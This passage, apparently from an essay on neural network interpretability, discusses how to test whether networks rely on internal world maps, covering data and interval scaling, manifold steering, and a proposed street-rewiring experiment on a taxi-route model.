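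Liu and colleagues did vary the quality of a map, by training small networks on simple waves with different amounts of data and different numbers of intervals. If Q is the share of variation in position that a readout explains, their results fit

1 − Q ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33),

where D is the amount of training data and V is the number of intervals. Doubling the number of intervals makes the unexplained share about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data cuts it by more than half.

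Varying the amount of data and the number of intervals produces networks whose maps range from poor to good, but it isn't a clean test of whether the networks rely on those maps. More data can improve predictions in ways unrelated to the map. Using fewer intervals improves the map but also makes the predictions coarser, and in a later experiment with orbits, an intermediate number of intervals gave the best predictions. Both changes can therefore affect predictive success other than through the map, which Woodward's account of causation rules out for a proper intervention.

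Anyone who distorts a map directly has to be careful about how the states move. If the twelve months lie on a circle in activation space, moving January's state in a straight line towards July's takes it through the middle of the circle, where there is no month. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) report in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that moving states along a curve produces natural changes in a network's behaviour, while moving them in a straight line produces unnatural outputs. A network that fails after a straight-line change may therefore be failing because it received a state it never normally encounters, rather than because its map became less accurate.

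A fairer experiment on the taxi network would keep each intersection's own pattern and change only which intersection follows which. Researchers could redirect one street at a time inside the network, so that going east from one corner activated the pattern for the wrong next corner. If the network relies on its street map, routes through that corner should fail while others still work, and the share of failed routes should rise as more streets change. After enough changes, the network would have what Vafa and colleagues thought they had found in 2024, a badly wrong map of Manhattan that it still uses to navigate.
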